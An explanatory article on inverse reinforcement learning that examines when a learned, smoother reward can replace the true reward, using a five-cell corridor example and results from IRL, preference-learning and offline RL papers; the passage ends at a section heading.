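# Using a reward learned from demonstrations in place of the true reward: when a smoother learned reward can be trusted

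## What a reward learned from demonstrations is

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. For many tasks, specifying that reward is the hard part. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from an expert's demonstrations, assuming that the expert acted well under it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell first formalized the problem in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. The standard example is driving, which is much easier to demonstrate than to specify as a reward. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, noted that a competent driver trades off following distance against speed, lane changes and nearness to pedestrians, but could not write down the weight given to each.

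Learning the reward instead of copying the actions should help an agent handle situations the expert never faced. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that has to cross a city quickly. A robot that copies the expert's turns has no turn to copy at a junction the expert never visited, but one that has learned to prefer fast roads with few stop signs can still choose a route there. It is therefore natural to want to train new agents on the fitted reward as if it were the true one. Whether that is justified depends on what kind of object the fitting procedure returns.

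### A robot in a corridor

As an example, a wheeled robot moves along a corridor of five cells. The fifth cell has a charging dock, and the third has a door to a storeroom. The *state* is the robot's location. The robot's *actions* are to move left, move right, stay put or, where there is a door, go through it. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The *reward* is the number the robot receives at each step. Here it is 1 for entering the dock, which ends the run, and 0 for anything else.

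A *discount* γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward t steps away by γᵗ, so later rewards count for less. The *return* of a run is the sum of its discounted rewards. With γ = 0.9, a robot that starts in the first cell and drives straight enters the dock on its fourth move, for a return of 0.9³ = 0.729. The *value function* of a policy gives the expected return from each state; for driving straight, it is 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1 in the first four cells. The best policy for a reward is the one with the highest expected return under that reward.

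The *true reward* is the standard by which someone ultimately judges behaviour. In experiments it is the benchmark's own reward, hidden from the learner. The *learned reward* is the output of the fitting procedure, and it becomes a *surrogate* when it is optimised in place of the true reward. *Regret* is the true return lost by following the best policy under the learned reward instead of the best policy under the true reward.

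Regret compares two rewards indirectly, because the direct ways fail. As *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) explains, two rewards with quite different numbers can have the same best policy, and two that agree almost everywhere can have different ones. Counting how often a policy's actions match the expert's also fails. For example, a policy that drives right in every cell except the fourth, where it turns back, agrees with the expert in three cells out of four but never docks. Its regret is 0.729, the most it could lose. However, computing regret requires the true reward, which an experimenter has but a user in the field usually does not.

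### Recipes for inferring a reward

Abbeel and Ng assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, R(s) = w·φ(s). In the corridor the features might be "in the dock" and "in the storeroom". Add up each feature along a run, with discounting, average over runs, and the result is the policy's feature expectations, μ(π). Because the reward is linear, the expected return of a policy is just w·μ(π). Suppose now that an agent's feature expectations lie within ε of the expert's, μ_E. Then for every weight vector of length at most 1, including the unknown true one,

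|w·μ(π) − w·μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε,

and the agent does about as well as the expert on a reward nobody has identified.

The algorithm looks for the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, trains a policy on those weights, and adds it to the collection. It repeats this until the margin falls below ε, then outputs the collection of policies to mix or choose from. Abbeel and Ng state that the procedure need not recover the underlying reward. Under the final weights, the expert hardly outperforms the best of the policies already found, and the guarantee does not extend to a new agent trained on those weights alone.

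Many different mixtures of behaviour match the same feature averages. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose among them by taking the distribution over trajectories that is as random as the matching allows. When actions have certain outcomes, this gives a trajectory τ the probability

P(τ) ∝ exp(R(τ)),

where R(τ) is the total reward along τ. Two routes with equal reward are equally likely, and one extra unit of reward makes a route e, or about 2.7, times as likely. Fitting means adjusting the weights to raise the probability of the demonstrations. The gradient is the expert's feature counts minus the counts the model expects, so at the optimum the features match once more.

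When outcomes are partly random, the formula needs adjusting, because plain entropy also favours actions with uncertain results. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) describes the usual fix, which is to count only the randomness in the agent's choices. In the resulting model, the demonstrator maximises return plus a bonus for randomising, and the demonstrator's lapses are treated as noise.

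Ziebart and colleagues fitted their model to more than 100,000 miles of GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh, using 22 features that describe roads and turns. On held-out trips, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72.4% for a baseline that picks the fastest route. They tested only how well the model predicts routes and did not train a new agent on the learned weights.

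Summing over trajectories is infeasible when a neural network controls a simulated body with continuous joints. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016), Ho and Ermon instead trained a classifier to tell the agent's states and actions from the expert's, and trained the agent to make them indistinguishable. Ideally, the agent ends up visiting each state and taking each action there as often as the expert does. But Fu, Luo and Levine point out in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) that the classifier then outputs 0.5 for every state and action, which makes it useless as a reward.

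Their own method, AIRL, builds a reward f into the classifier:

D(s,a) = exp f(s,a) / (exp f(s,a) + π(a|s)).

Each round runs the current policy π, trains D to distinguish π's data from the expert's, sets the policy's reward to log D − log(1 − D), and improves the policy on that reward. In this simple form, f converges to the expert's advantage function, which scores each action relative to the value the expert expects from that state. This is a valid reward, but training on it largely amounts to copying the expert. Fu and colleagues therefore split f into a reward term g(s) and a correction, γh(s′) − h(s), where s′ is the next state, and keep only g. They prove that g equals the true reward up to a constant if the environment is deterministic and the true reward depends only on the state. A *frozen reward* is a learned reward, such as g, that stays fixed while a new agent trains on it.

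### Why the answer is never unique

Give the corridor robot a reward of zero everywhere. Every policy now has a return of 0, so driving straight to the dock is a best policy, and so is sitting in the storeroom. The same holds for any expert in any environment. Zhao, Wang and Bai (2024), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, accordingly call it trivial to find one reward that fits, and restate a classical result that describes all of them. For a task of fixed length without discounting, choose any number V(s) for each state and any penalty A(s,a) ≥ 0 for each action. Then

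r(s,a) = V(s) − E[V(s′)] − A(s,a) × (1 if the expert never takes a in s, otherwise 0)

is a reward under which the expert is optimal. (V and A may vary with the time step, and V is zero once the task is over.) To see why, add the reward up along a run. On average the V terms cancel except for the first, which no action can affect. Only the penalties are left, and the expert never incurs one. Conversely, every suitably bounded reward that makes the expert optimal has this form. Setting V and A to zero gives the zero reward back.

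In discounted tasks, the free choice of V corresponds to *potential shaping*, which adds the discounted potential of the next state minus the potential of the present one and leaves the best policies unchanged. Multiplying a reward by a positive number also leaves them unchanged, but in the maximum entropy model doubling every reward squares the odds between two routes, so the fitted scale reflects how consistently the demonstrator acted. Adding a constant to every reward, which Arora and Doshi also count as harmless, is harmless only if the agent cannot control when the run ends. In the corridor, an extra 0.2 per step is worth 2 to a robot that never docks, while driving straight to the dock brings in about 1.42.

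Even unlimited demonstrations would not remove the ambiguity. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, study the ambiguity that remains, and their framework gives a useful way to decide whether it matters. If all the rewards that would have produced the same data lead to the same outcome in the intended use, there is no need to know which one is true. Otherwise, the data are insufficient for that use, however many demonstrations there are.

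The storeroom gives a case where it does matter. Suppose every demonstration starts in the corridor and drives straight to the dock, and the learned reward is the true reward plus 0.09 for each step the robot stays in the storeroom. Staying there forever is worth 0.09/(1 − 0.9) = 0.9. From the third cell, going through the door is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which is less than the 0.9 for driving on, so the expert is still optimal in every state it visited. But a robot that starts in the storeroom gets 0.9 by staying and 0.81 by leaving, so it never leaves and loses all 0.81 of the true return available from there. Gleave and Toyer point out that many of the differences between rewards that fit the demonstrations change the best policy, though perhaps only in states the demonstrations never reached, where the data would not reveal the change. How much these differences can affect the policy depends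 on *coverage*, the share of what an agent could do that appears in the data.

An algorithm still has to return one reward, so it needs a rule for choosing among those that fit the demonstrations equally well. According to *Learning from humans* in The Gradient, Ng and Russell preferred rewards that put a wide gap between the expert's action and the next best. They also preferred small rewards, which pushes the reward in most states to exactly zero. Where the demonstrations don't determine the reward, this kind of preference largely fixes its shape.

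### Smoothness, the best policy and ease of learning

People use "smooth" of a reward in two senses. A reward is *smooth in state* if similar states and actions get similar rewards. The usual measure is the Lipschitz constant, the largest change in reward per unit change of input:

L = max |R(x) − R(x′)| / distance(x, x′).

A reward is *smooth in time* if it is spread over the steps that lead to success instead of arriving at one moment. A reward can be smooth in state without being smooth in time, and vice versa. In a corridor a hundred metres long, a reward that climbs gently over the last metre is smooth in state but not in time, because the robot gets no reward for the first ninety-nine metres. A reward of 0.25 at each of four painted lines along the corridor is smoother in time, but it isn't smooth in state because it jumps at every line.

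With distance measured in cells, the true reward of the small corridor has L = 1, because it rises from 0 to 1 between the fourth cell and the dock. A reward that is zero everywhere has L = 0. It is as smooth and as uninformative as a reward can be, so a low L alone is not a reason to trust a learned reward.

Smoothness may make a reward easier to learn from, but that doesn't make its best policy the right one. Under the true reward, a robot that moves at random receives nothing until it reaches the dock, which takes a short time with five cells but would take much longer in a large building. Suppose we replace the true reward with a ramp that gives 0.25 for each step that ends in the second cell, 0.5 in the third, 0.75 in the fourth and 1 for the dock. L falls to 0.25, and the robot's first move to the right earns a reward. The ramp is smooth in both senses and easy to learn from. However,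 its best policy is to drive to the fourth cell and park there, because collecting 0.75 a step forever gives a return of about 6.8 from the start, while driving into the dock ends the run with about 2.0. Parking in the fourth cell has a true return of zero.

Potential shaping can also give early signals without changing the best policy. But Fu and colleagues note that a shaped reward that speeds up learning in the environment where it was fitted can stop producing the best behaviour once the dynamics change.

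No policy earns more true return than the best policy for the true reward. So if an agent trained on a learned reward earns more true return than an agent trained on the true reward, the second agent fell short of the best policy available to it. This result is evidence about how the two agents learned, but it leaves open whether the two rewards have the same best policy.

### Four claims for a surrogate

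How much a learned reward has to get right depends on the job. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, observe that when IRL is only an aid to imitation, the inferred preferences need not be the demonstrator's real ones as long as they help, whereas somebody who wants to know what the demonstrator is after needs them to be faithful. Between copying and full faithfulness there are several steps, and it helps to keep them apart:

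1. The reward reproduces the expert here. An agent trained alongside the reward, in the environment of the demonstrations, does about as well as the expert. Feature matching guarantees this much when its assumptions hold, and the user can throw the reward away afterwards.
2. It trains a new agent here. Somebody freezes the reward, starts a fresh agent from scratch and scores it by the true reward. *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (2024) uses this test, with a million steps of retraining.
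3. It trains a new agent in changed conditions, such as another starting point or different dynamics. The same work repeats its test with the body mass of the simulated robot altered.
4. It will bear optimising well beyond the expert. The demonstrations contain nothing better than the expert, so here the agent is heading for behaviour on which the reward is pure extrapolation.

The storeroom reward passes at the first step but fails at the third. Evidence for one claim is weak evidence for the next, because each new use involves states or policies on which the fitted rewards could differ.

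For the fourth claim, Zhao and colleagues give a sufficient condition that shows how demanding the claim is. Suppose the learned reward never exceeds the true reward, and some nearly optimal policy has about the same return under both. Then an agent that plans well on the learned reward loses little true return. The agent's true return is at least its learned return, because the learned reward never overestimates. Its learned return is at least roughly that of the nearly optimal policy, because the agent planned well. That policy's learned return is close to its true return, which is close to the maximum. Underestimating the reward for bad behaviour does no harm in this argument, but a single overestimate can break it if the agent can reach the place where it occurs.

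All these tests take the true reward as given, but in a benchmark, that reward is something people designed. Fu and colleagues follow the common procedure of training an expert on the benchmark's reward, hiding that reward, fitting a new one to the expert's runs, and comparing the results. In their gridworld experiment, Abbeel and Ng drew the true reward at random, giving each of 64 blocks a 90% chance of having zero reward. They report that in practice, engineers often adjust a reward by hand until the behaviour looks right. A benchmark reward tuned this way may already contain a good deal of shaping, added to help agents learn. For driving, Abbeel and Ng suggest in a footnote that the "true" reward is perhaps "our 'personal happiness'", which nobody knows how to write as a function of the car's state.

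## The argument for training on a smoother reward, and the results behind it

Agents trained on a learned reward sometimes earn more true return than agents trained on the true reward itself. The usual explanation rests on two premises:

- Sharp rewards are hard to fit. If the reward jumps between similar states, the network that estimates the value function fits it badly, and the policy built on that estimate suffers.
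- Learned rewards are smoother. A reward fitted to behaviour keeps the trend of the true reward and loses the jumps.

So, the argument goes, an agent trained on the learned reward will do better by the true reward. But the premises don't quite get there. Call the *shortfall* on a reward the gap, in true return, between that reward's best policy and the policy the learner actually reaches. Then the gain from switching to the learned reward is exactly

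gain = shortfall on the true reward − shortfall on the learned reward − regret.

Both premises are about the shortfalls, but the argument also requires regret to be smaller than the saving. Smoothness does not guarantee this. The ramp in the corridor, for example, was easy to learn from but had the largest possible regret.

### Why jumps are hard to learn from

Many reinforcement learning algorithms train a network Q(s,a) to estimate the return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. In temporal-difference learning, the network's target is

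r(s,a) + γQ(s′,a′),

the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next step. The network therefore learns partly from its own output, which is called *bootstrapping*. The policy then shifts towards actions with a high Q. An *off-policy* learner does all this with stored experience from earlier versions of the policy, which saves data but makes the process less stable.

Advice to keep rewards smooth goes back at least to Hafner and Riedmiller (2011), who studied controllers for industrial processes in *Reinforcement learning in feedback control*. According to Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis (2020), in *Lipschitzness Is All You Need to Tame Off-Policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, they gave this advice because sharp changes in reward are hard for a network to represent, and a smoother substitute with the same trends helped in practice. The engineers made the substitute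 from a reward they already had, so they could check that it kept the trends, which someone with only a learned reward can't do directly.

Blondé and colleagues worked out the mechanism for adversarial imitation, where the reward comes from a classifier D trained to tell the expert from the agent. The classifier can overfit, giving high rewards only in narrow peaks around the expert's recorded steps. The target for Q includes the reward directly, so a peak in the reward produces a peak in the target, which the policy is then trained to seek. Estimating values from the total reward of whole runs would dilute a single peak, but bootstrapping does not.

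Their remedy is a *gradient penalty*, an extra term in the classifier's loss:

λ E[(‖∇D(s,a)‖ − k)²].

Here ∇D is the slope of the classifier's output with respect to the state and action, k is the target slope (often 1), and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The original version averages the penalty over random points on the lines between expert data and agent data, so it smooths D only around those points. The agent's reward is −log(1 − D). Its slope is the slope of D divided by 1 − D, so it stays moderate unless D is close to 1, where the classifier labels the input as expert data with near certainty. At D = 0.5, the reward is twice as steep as D.

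A smooth reward also limits how steep the value function can be. Suppose that the environment and the policy are deterministic and that the reward has Lipschitz constant δ. Let A be the most by which one step of the environment can magnify a small difference in state and action, and B the most the policy's action can change per unit change of state. Two state-action pairs a distance ε apart lead to next states at most Aε apart, and to next state-action pairs at most A√(1+B²)ε apart. After k steps, the rewards differ by at most δ(A√(1+B²))ᵏε. Adding these up with discounting gives

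Lipschitz constant of Q ≤ δ / (1 − γA√(1+B²)),

provided that γA√(1+B²) is below 1. Blondé and colleagues give a smaller constant, δ/√(1−γ²C) with C = A² max(1,B²), but their proof adds squared lengths where the triangle inequality only allows adding the lengths themselves. In a world where nothing moves and γ = 0.9, the same reward repeats forever, so the value function can be 10 times as steep as the reward, whereas their formula allows only about 2.3 times. Their qualitative point survives the correction.

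The bound gives the argument only limited support. If small differences grow quickly, as when a robot is about to fall over, γA√(1+B²) exceeds 1 and there is no bound. A sharp reward can also produce a smooth value function. In the corridor, the reward jumps by 1 at the dock, but the value of driving straight climbs from 0.729 to 1 over the first four cells in steps of 0.1 or less. Finally, a reward of zero everywhere satisfies the bound as well as any other reward.

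### With and without the penalty

Blondé and colleagues tested the gradient penalty on simulated bodies ranging from a double pendulum to a humanoid, usually with 10 expert demonstrations thinned to about 50 steps each. Off-policy agents trained without it collected almost no true reward. Spectral normalisation, which rescales the network's weights to limit the network's slope, helped slightly. Adding noise to the labels of the expert's examples helped more, but still left the agents far behind the expert. Agents trained with the gradient penalty came close to expert level, and the difference was large on every body except the pendulum.

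All these runs already smoothed Q directly by adding noise to the action in the target, but that was evidently not enough without a smooth reward. In the on-policy version of the method, however, agents reached top performance without the penalty, and on two of the five bodies tested they did so sooner than with it. Blondé and colleagues take this to mean that bootstrapping is the bottleneck. If so, the premise that sharp rewards are hard to fit applies more to learners that rely on bootstrapping than to reinforcement learning in general.

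Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) got more mixed results in a much larger study, *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, which trained over 500,000 agents on ten tasks while varying more than 50 design choices. Spectral normalisation did best overall. The gradient penalty did slightly worse, level with two standard remedies for overfitting: dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, and weight decay, which shrinks the weights. On the four easiest bodies, all of which Blondé and colleagues had also used, agents did excellently without any regulariser. Unregularised classifiers worked best with a learning rate more than a hundred times lower than the agent's, and Orsini and colleagues suspect that this slow learning is itself a form of regularisation.

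In a later version of their paper, Blondé and colleagues reply that dropout and weight decay also limit how abruptly a network's output can change, so all the successful methods encourage smoothness, explicitly or implicitly. This is plausible, but it makes the smoothness explanation hard to test, because each of these methods also reduces overfitting. Neither study distinguishes a smooth reward from one that has merely not memorised the demonstrations.

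These experiments support the premise that sharp rewards are hard to fit, at least for off-policy learners. They count somewhat against the premise that learned rewards are smoother, because the sharp reward that stopped the agents from learning was itself learned, and it became smooth only when the researchers forced it to. The experiments also don't show a learned reward outperforming the true one, since the agents were trying to match an expert that had trained on the true reward.

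### Two wins over the true reward

Christiano and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, did report such a win. In their method, a person watches two clips of an agent, each lasting one or two seconds, and picks the better one. The learned reward r̂ assigns the choice a probability,

P(first clip preferred) = exp(Σ₁r̂) / (exp(Σ₁r̂) + exp(Σ₂r̂)),

where Σ₁r̂ and Σ₂r̂ are the total learned rewards over the two clips. Fitting adjusts r̂ to make the recorded choices likely. New comparisons keep arriving while the agent trains, so the reward is not frozen.

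As a controlled test, the researchers replaced the person comparing clips with a program that always chose the clip with more true reward. Across eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 1,400 of these comparisons did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward itself. The researchers suggest that the learned reward may have a more helpful shape, because the fitting procedure gives positive reward to any behaviour usually followed by high reward. That would smooth the reward over time, whereas the penalty on the classifier smooths it across states.

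Extra knowledge can't explain this win, because the program's answers contain nothing that isn't in the true reward. When the judges are human, though, extra knowledge is a possible explanation. On a task with a four-legged robot, human comparisons beat synthetic ones, apparently because the instructions asked people to prefer a robot that stood upright. In the racing game Enduro, people rewarded any progress towards overtaking, and the agent outperformed one trained by the same kind of algorithm on the game's score. OpenAI's announcement, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), attributes wins like these to people shaping the reward better than the benchmark's author did. This is a good reason to use human feedback, but it is a different explanation from smoothing.

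Even the slight improvement from synthetic comparisons has other possible causes. Christiano and colleagues rescaled the learned reward to a fixed spread and adjusted the exploration bonus to suit a reward that changes during training, and either change could account for the improvement. It also didn't carry over to all the Atari games they tried. On Space Invaders and Breakout, training on synthetic comparisons never matched training on the true reward.

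Larger wins come from *offline* reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns from a fixed log of past behaviour and never acts in the environment during training. Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues (2025), in *TROFI*, wanted to train video game characters from logs of play that contain no rewards. Their method ranks some of the logged runs from worst to best and fits a reward to the ranking, using the same formula as for pairs of clips. The fitted reward depends only on the state. They then freeze it, label every step in the log with it, and train a policy π to maximise

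λQ(s,π(s)) − (π(s) − a)²,

averaged over the log. The squared term keeps the policy near the logged action a, and λ is a constant divided by the average size of Q. In the experiments, the rankings came from the true returns and not from people.

The main tests use logs of three simulated bodies from D4RL, a standard collection. A "medium" log comes from one partly trained policy, and a "medium-replay" log contains everything a policy did while training to that level. In the table, 0 is random behaviour and 100 is expert level. "Copying" means imitating the logged actions without using any reward.

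| Log | Copying | Constant reward | Random reward | True reward | TROFI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hopper-medium | 30.0 | 36.5 | 49.0 | 59.3 | 80.3 |
| halfcheetah-medium | 36.6 | 26.8 | 17.0 | 48.2 | 55.1 |
| walker2d-medium | 11.4 | 50.1 | 43.9 | 83.8 | 76.8 |
| hopper-medium-replay | 19.7 | 24.9 | 20.7 | 64.2 | 86.1 |
| halfcheetah-medium-replay | 34.7 | 31.8 | 1.0 | 44.2 | 45.3 |
| walker2d-medium-replay | 8.3 | 25.7 | 12.6 | 78.1 | 52.7 |

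On six further logs that contain expert runs, TROFI and the true reward score within four points of each other. TROFI's advantage comes mostly from the hopper, a one-legged robot. TROFI scores 43 points more than the true reward on the two hopper logs in the table, but only 25 points more in total over all twelve logs, so the true reward is ahead on the other ten combined. On walker2d-medium-replay, TROFI scores 25 points less than the true reward, and its results there vary widely from run to run.

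Part of the advantage may also come from tuning. Sestini and colleagues tried ranking 5%, 10%, 50% or 100% of the runs and reported the best choice for each log. On halfcheetah-medium, TROFI scores 55.1 with 5% of the runs ranked but 43.2 with all of them, which is below the true reward's 48.2. On hopper-medium, TROFI beats the true reward by at least 10 points at all four settings, so its advantage there doesn't depend on this choice.

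To find out why a learned reward could outperform the true one, Sestini and colleagues first measured how well the value functions from four of the logs correlate with the actual discounted return under the reward each was trained on. On halfcheetah-medium, the correlation is 0.56 for TROFI and 0.14 for the true reward. On walker2d-medium, where the true reward scores higher, it is 0.45 for TROFI and 0.53 for the true reward. These results are consistent with the premise that some rewards are harder to fit than others. But on hopper-medium, the scores differ by 21 points even though the correlations are 0.99 and 0.98.

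Sestini and colleagues also checked how often the value function rates an expert's action above a random one. On hopper-medium this happens 26% of the time with TROFI's reward and 10% with the true reward, while ranking actions by chance would give about 50%. Both value functions therefore overrate actions that are missing from the log, and the squared term may be keeping the policies sensible. The researchers did not measure the smoothness of either reward. TROFI's reward correlates strongly with the true one, which supports the idea that it keeps the trend, but it is still only an inference that it loses the jumps.

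Neither of these winning rewards came from demonstrations alone. Comparisons and rankings cover poor behaviour as well as good and show which of two mediocre runs is better, which demonstrations from a single expert can't show. In both controlled tests, the comparisons or rankings were also generated from the true reward, which a user who needs IRL doesn't have. Better coverage makes low regret more likely, so these results are weak evidence about a reward fitted only to an expert's runs.

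### Wins without a better reward

In another experiment, Sestini and colleagues applied linear transformations to the true reward on halfcheetah-medium, such as multiplying it by a constant, to bring it closer to TROFI's reward, and the agent's performance improved. Because every run in that dataset has the same length, these changes don't affect which policies are best. They also don't make the reward smoother, since each jump stays the same size relative to the reward's overall range. At least some of the true reward's disadvantage therefore came from its scale or offset rather than its lack of smoothness.

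Adding a constant to every reward can also matter in this algorithm because it can change λ. A positive constant raises Q everywhere without changing which action has the highest Q. If Q was already positive, its average size grows, so λ shrinks and the squared term gets more weight. The agent then stays closer to the logged behaviour, which may raise or lower its score depending on the log.

More surprisingly, agents can do well with no useful reward. On hopper-medium, agents trained on random rewards score 49.0, compared with 30.0 for copying. On walker2d-medium, a constant reward scores 50.1, compared with 11.4 for copying. Sestini and colleagues also ran tests in a 3D game, where TROFI scores 34.5, the true reward 34.4, copying 33.8 and a constant reward 33.1. These scores are so close that the game hardly tests the reward.

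Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, attribute the effect to a property of the algorithms combined with a property of the logs. Offline algorithms are pessimistic, meaning that they assume the worst about actions missing from the log because they can't try them to see what happens. One simple algorithm subtracts a penalty proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of times the log contains a given action in a given state. If the reward is zero everywhere, only the penalty is left, and the agent looks for a course of action that keeps it among well-logged states and actions for as long as possible. Li and colleagues call this the *survival instinct*. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves the problem of maximising the given reward while staying within the data.

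Whether staying within the data is good behaviour depends on the log. A hopper run ends when the robot falls, so longer runs tend to score higher, and in hopper-medium the score is almost proportional to run length. An agent that avoids running out of data therefore avoids falling. Copying the log doesn't achieve this, because a common action may still lead to a fall several steps later. If the corridor robot's log contains only an expert's straight drives to the dock, a pessimistic agent will drive straight there under any reward.

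Li and colleagues trained about 16,000 agents with five offline algorithms, replacing the true reward with zeros, random numbers or its negative. On logs where longer runs are better, including hopper-medium and walker2d-medium, the two algorithms proven to be pessimistic generally did well with these wrong rewards. In a few cases they did better than with the true reward, even when the replacement carried no information about the task.

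The effect was weaker on medium-replay logs, where a policy can stay within the data in many ways, some of them poor. On halfcheetah, where run length is uninformative, wrong rewards mostly did no better than copying. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found a similar divide when they replaced the true reward with zero or with the log's average reward. Training on these replacements often gave expert performance on expert-only logs, but performance dropped significantly in a maze where the log consists of trips to random goals.

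TROFI's big win on hopper-medium is weak evidence that the learned reward is better, because the survival instinct helps most there. Its other big win, on hopper-medium-replay, must depend heavily on what its reward contains, because TROFI scores 86.1 while constant and random rewards score only 24.9 and 20.7. The strength of the survival instinct also varies with the algorithm. On the expert log for walker2d, all five algorithms that Li and colleagues tested could reach expert level with wrong rewards, but TROFI's algorithm scores only 14.1 with a constant reward.

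Agents that learn by acting in the environment can get similar help. The reward −log(1 − D) is always positive, so if falling ends the run, an agent gets more reward by staying upright, whatever the classifier has learned. Orsini and colleagues found that this reward did much better than other rewards on such tasks, until they removed the advantage by also giving rewards for the time after a run ends. They concluded that much of the learning had come from this bias toward longer runs, not from imitating the expert. For this reason, Christiano and colleagues had removed early endings from their tasks and changed the true reward to penalize falling instead.

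### The controls a win needs

Each of these alternative explanations suggests a control, which should use the same algorithm, data and amount of tuning as the agent trained on the learned reward.

| Reward given to the agent | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| A constant | The log, or the rule for ending runs, already teaches the task |
| Random numbers | As above, with the variation of a real reward but none of its content |
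| The true reward, rescaled | The learned reward merely has more convenient units |
| The true reward, deliberately smoothed | Smoothness itself causes the gain |

If the length of a run can vary, a positive constant reward encourages the agent to keep going and a negative one encourages it to stop, so it makes sense to try both. The average of random rewards has the same effect. Sestini and colleagues drew theirs from between −1 and 1, which averages zero, whereas Li and colleagues used 0 to 1, which on average favors longer runs.

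Li and colleagues recommend training on wrong rewards as a routine check, and turn the results into a score for the log:

J* / (J* − J_worst),

where J* is the best achievable return and J_worst is the lowest true return among agents trained on zero, random and negated rewards. If the best possible return is 100 and the worst of these agents gets 80, the score is 5. If it gets nothing, the score is 1. A win on a log with a high score says little about the reward, so logs with scores near 1 make better tests.

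A first version of the rescaled control is the true reward adjusted to have the same average and spread as the learned one. If the agent can affect the length of the run, it is safer to match only the spread, by multiplying the true reward by a constant. If the rescaled reward closes the gap, the result is evidence about the optimiser's settings and gives the user no reason to prefer the learned reward.

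The most direct test of the argument is to smooth the true reward, for example by averaging it over nearby states until it is about as steep as the learned reward. If training on the smoothed reward works better than training on the original, and as well as training on the learned reward, smoothness is a good explanation. If it works no better than training on the original, the learned reward's advantage must come from something else. However, too much smoothing can change the best policy, so a poor result might reflect regret from optimizing the altered reward, even if the premise that sharp rewards are hard to fit is correct.

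One experiment by Christiano and colleagues comes close to this test. They fitted the network to the total true reward of each clip instead of to comparisons between clips. If passing the true reward through a network were enough to produce the benefit, this version should have done about as well as the one fitted to comparisons. On the robotics tasks, it did much worse. They think this is probably because the size of the rewards varies widely, which makes exact totals hard to predict, while a comparison only requires the network to get the order right.

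## Smoothing that keeps the best behaviour and smoothing that changes it

Whether smoothing changes a reward's best policy depends on the kind of smoothing as well as the amount. One kind keeps the best policy the same at any strength, while others can change it with a single light pass.

### Adding a potential

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which additions to a reward are safe. Choose any bounded function Φ that assigns a number, the potential, to each state. For a move from s to s′, pay the agent

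R′(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The theorem states that R′ and R have the same best policies. To prove it, add up the extra terms along any run s₀, s₁, s₂, …:

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + … = −Φ(s₀).

Each potential after the first is added once and subtracted once, so these terms cancel, and the last term shrinks to zero with γᵗ. Shaping therefore changes every policy's expected return from a given starting state by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), so the policy that was best before is still best.

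Because every return shifts by the same amount, the transformation preserves the best policy, the full ranking of policies and the gaps between their returns. Klassen (2016) points out in lecture slides on the theorem, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, that near-optimal policies therefore stay near-optimal. This matters because learners rarely find the exact optimum.

In the corridor, number the cells 0 to 4, with the dock at 4, and keep γ at 0.9. Let the potential of cell s be s/4, except at the dock, where the run ends and the potential is 0. Driving straight now pays:

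| Move | True reward | γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 | 0.9 × 0.25 − 0 | 0.225 |
| 1 to 2 | 0 | 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.25 | 0.2 |
| 2 to 3 | 0 | 0.9 × 0.75 − 0.5 | 0.175 |
| 3 to 4 | 1 | 0 − 0.75 | 0.25 |

The shaped reward is much smoother in time, because it gives four nearly equal rewards instead of a single one at the end. The discounted sum is still 0.225 + 0.18 + 0.14175 + 0.18225 = 0.729, because Φ is 0 in the starting cell.

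The ramp discussed earlier also rewarded the robot for getting closer to the dock, but the best policy under it was to park in cell 3. Under the shaped reward, each step parked there gives 0.9 × 0.75 − 0.75 = −0.075. If the robot stays there forever, these losses cancel the reward it collected on the way, so parking has a return of exactly 0, as it does under the true reward.

Klassen uses the example of a bicycle to show the danger of bonuses that don't come from a potential. The bicycle gets a reward of 100 for reaching a goal and -1 for every move, with no discounting. Adding a bonus of 3 for each move towards the goal makes the reward 2 for a step forward, while a step back still gives -1. Going back and forth then earns 1 per round trip, and doing it forever earns more than reaching the goal. If the bonus came from a potential that rises by 3 with each step towards the goal, a step back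 would subtract the 3 again. Randløv and Alstrøm ran into this problem in 1998 with a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal without penalising it for riding away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the start.

The most helpful potential is the true value function. With it, every move towards the dock in the corridor has a reward of exactly 0, while staying put or backing up has a negative reward, so a robot can pick the right action by looking one step ahead. But along the expert's route, this reward is identical to one that is zero everywhere, which gives the robot no guidance. The two differ only on moves the expert never made, so examining a learned reward along the demonstrations can't show which one it resembles.

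### What the theorem requires

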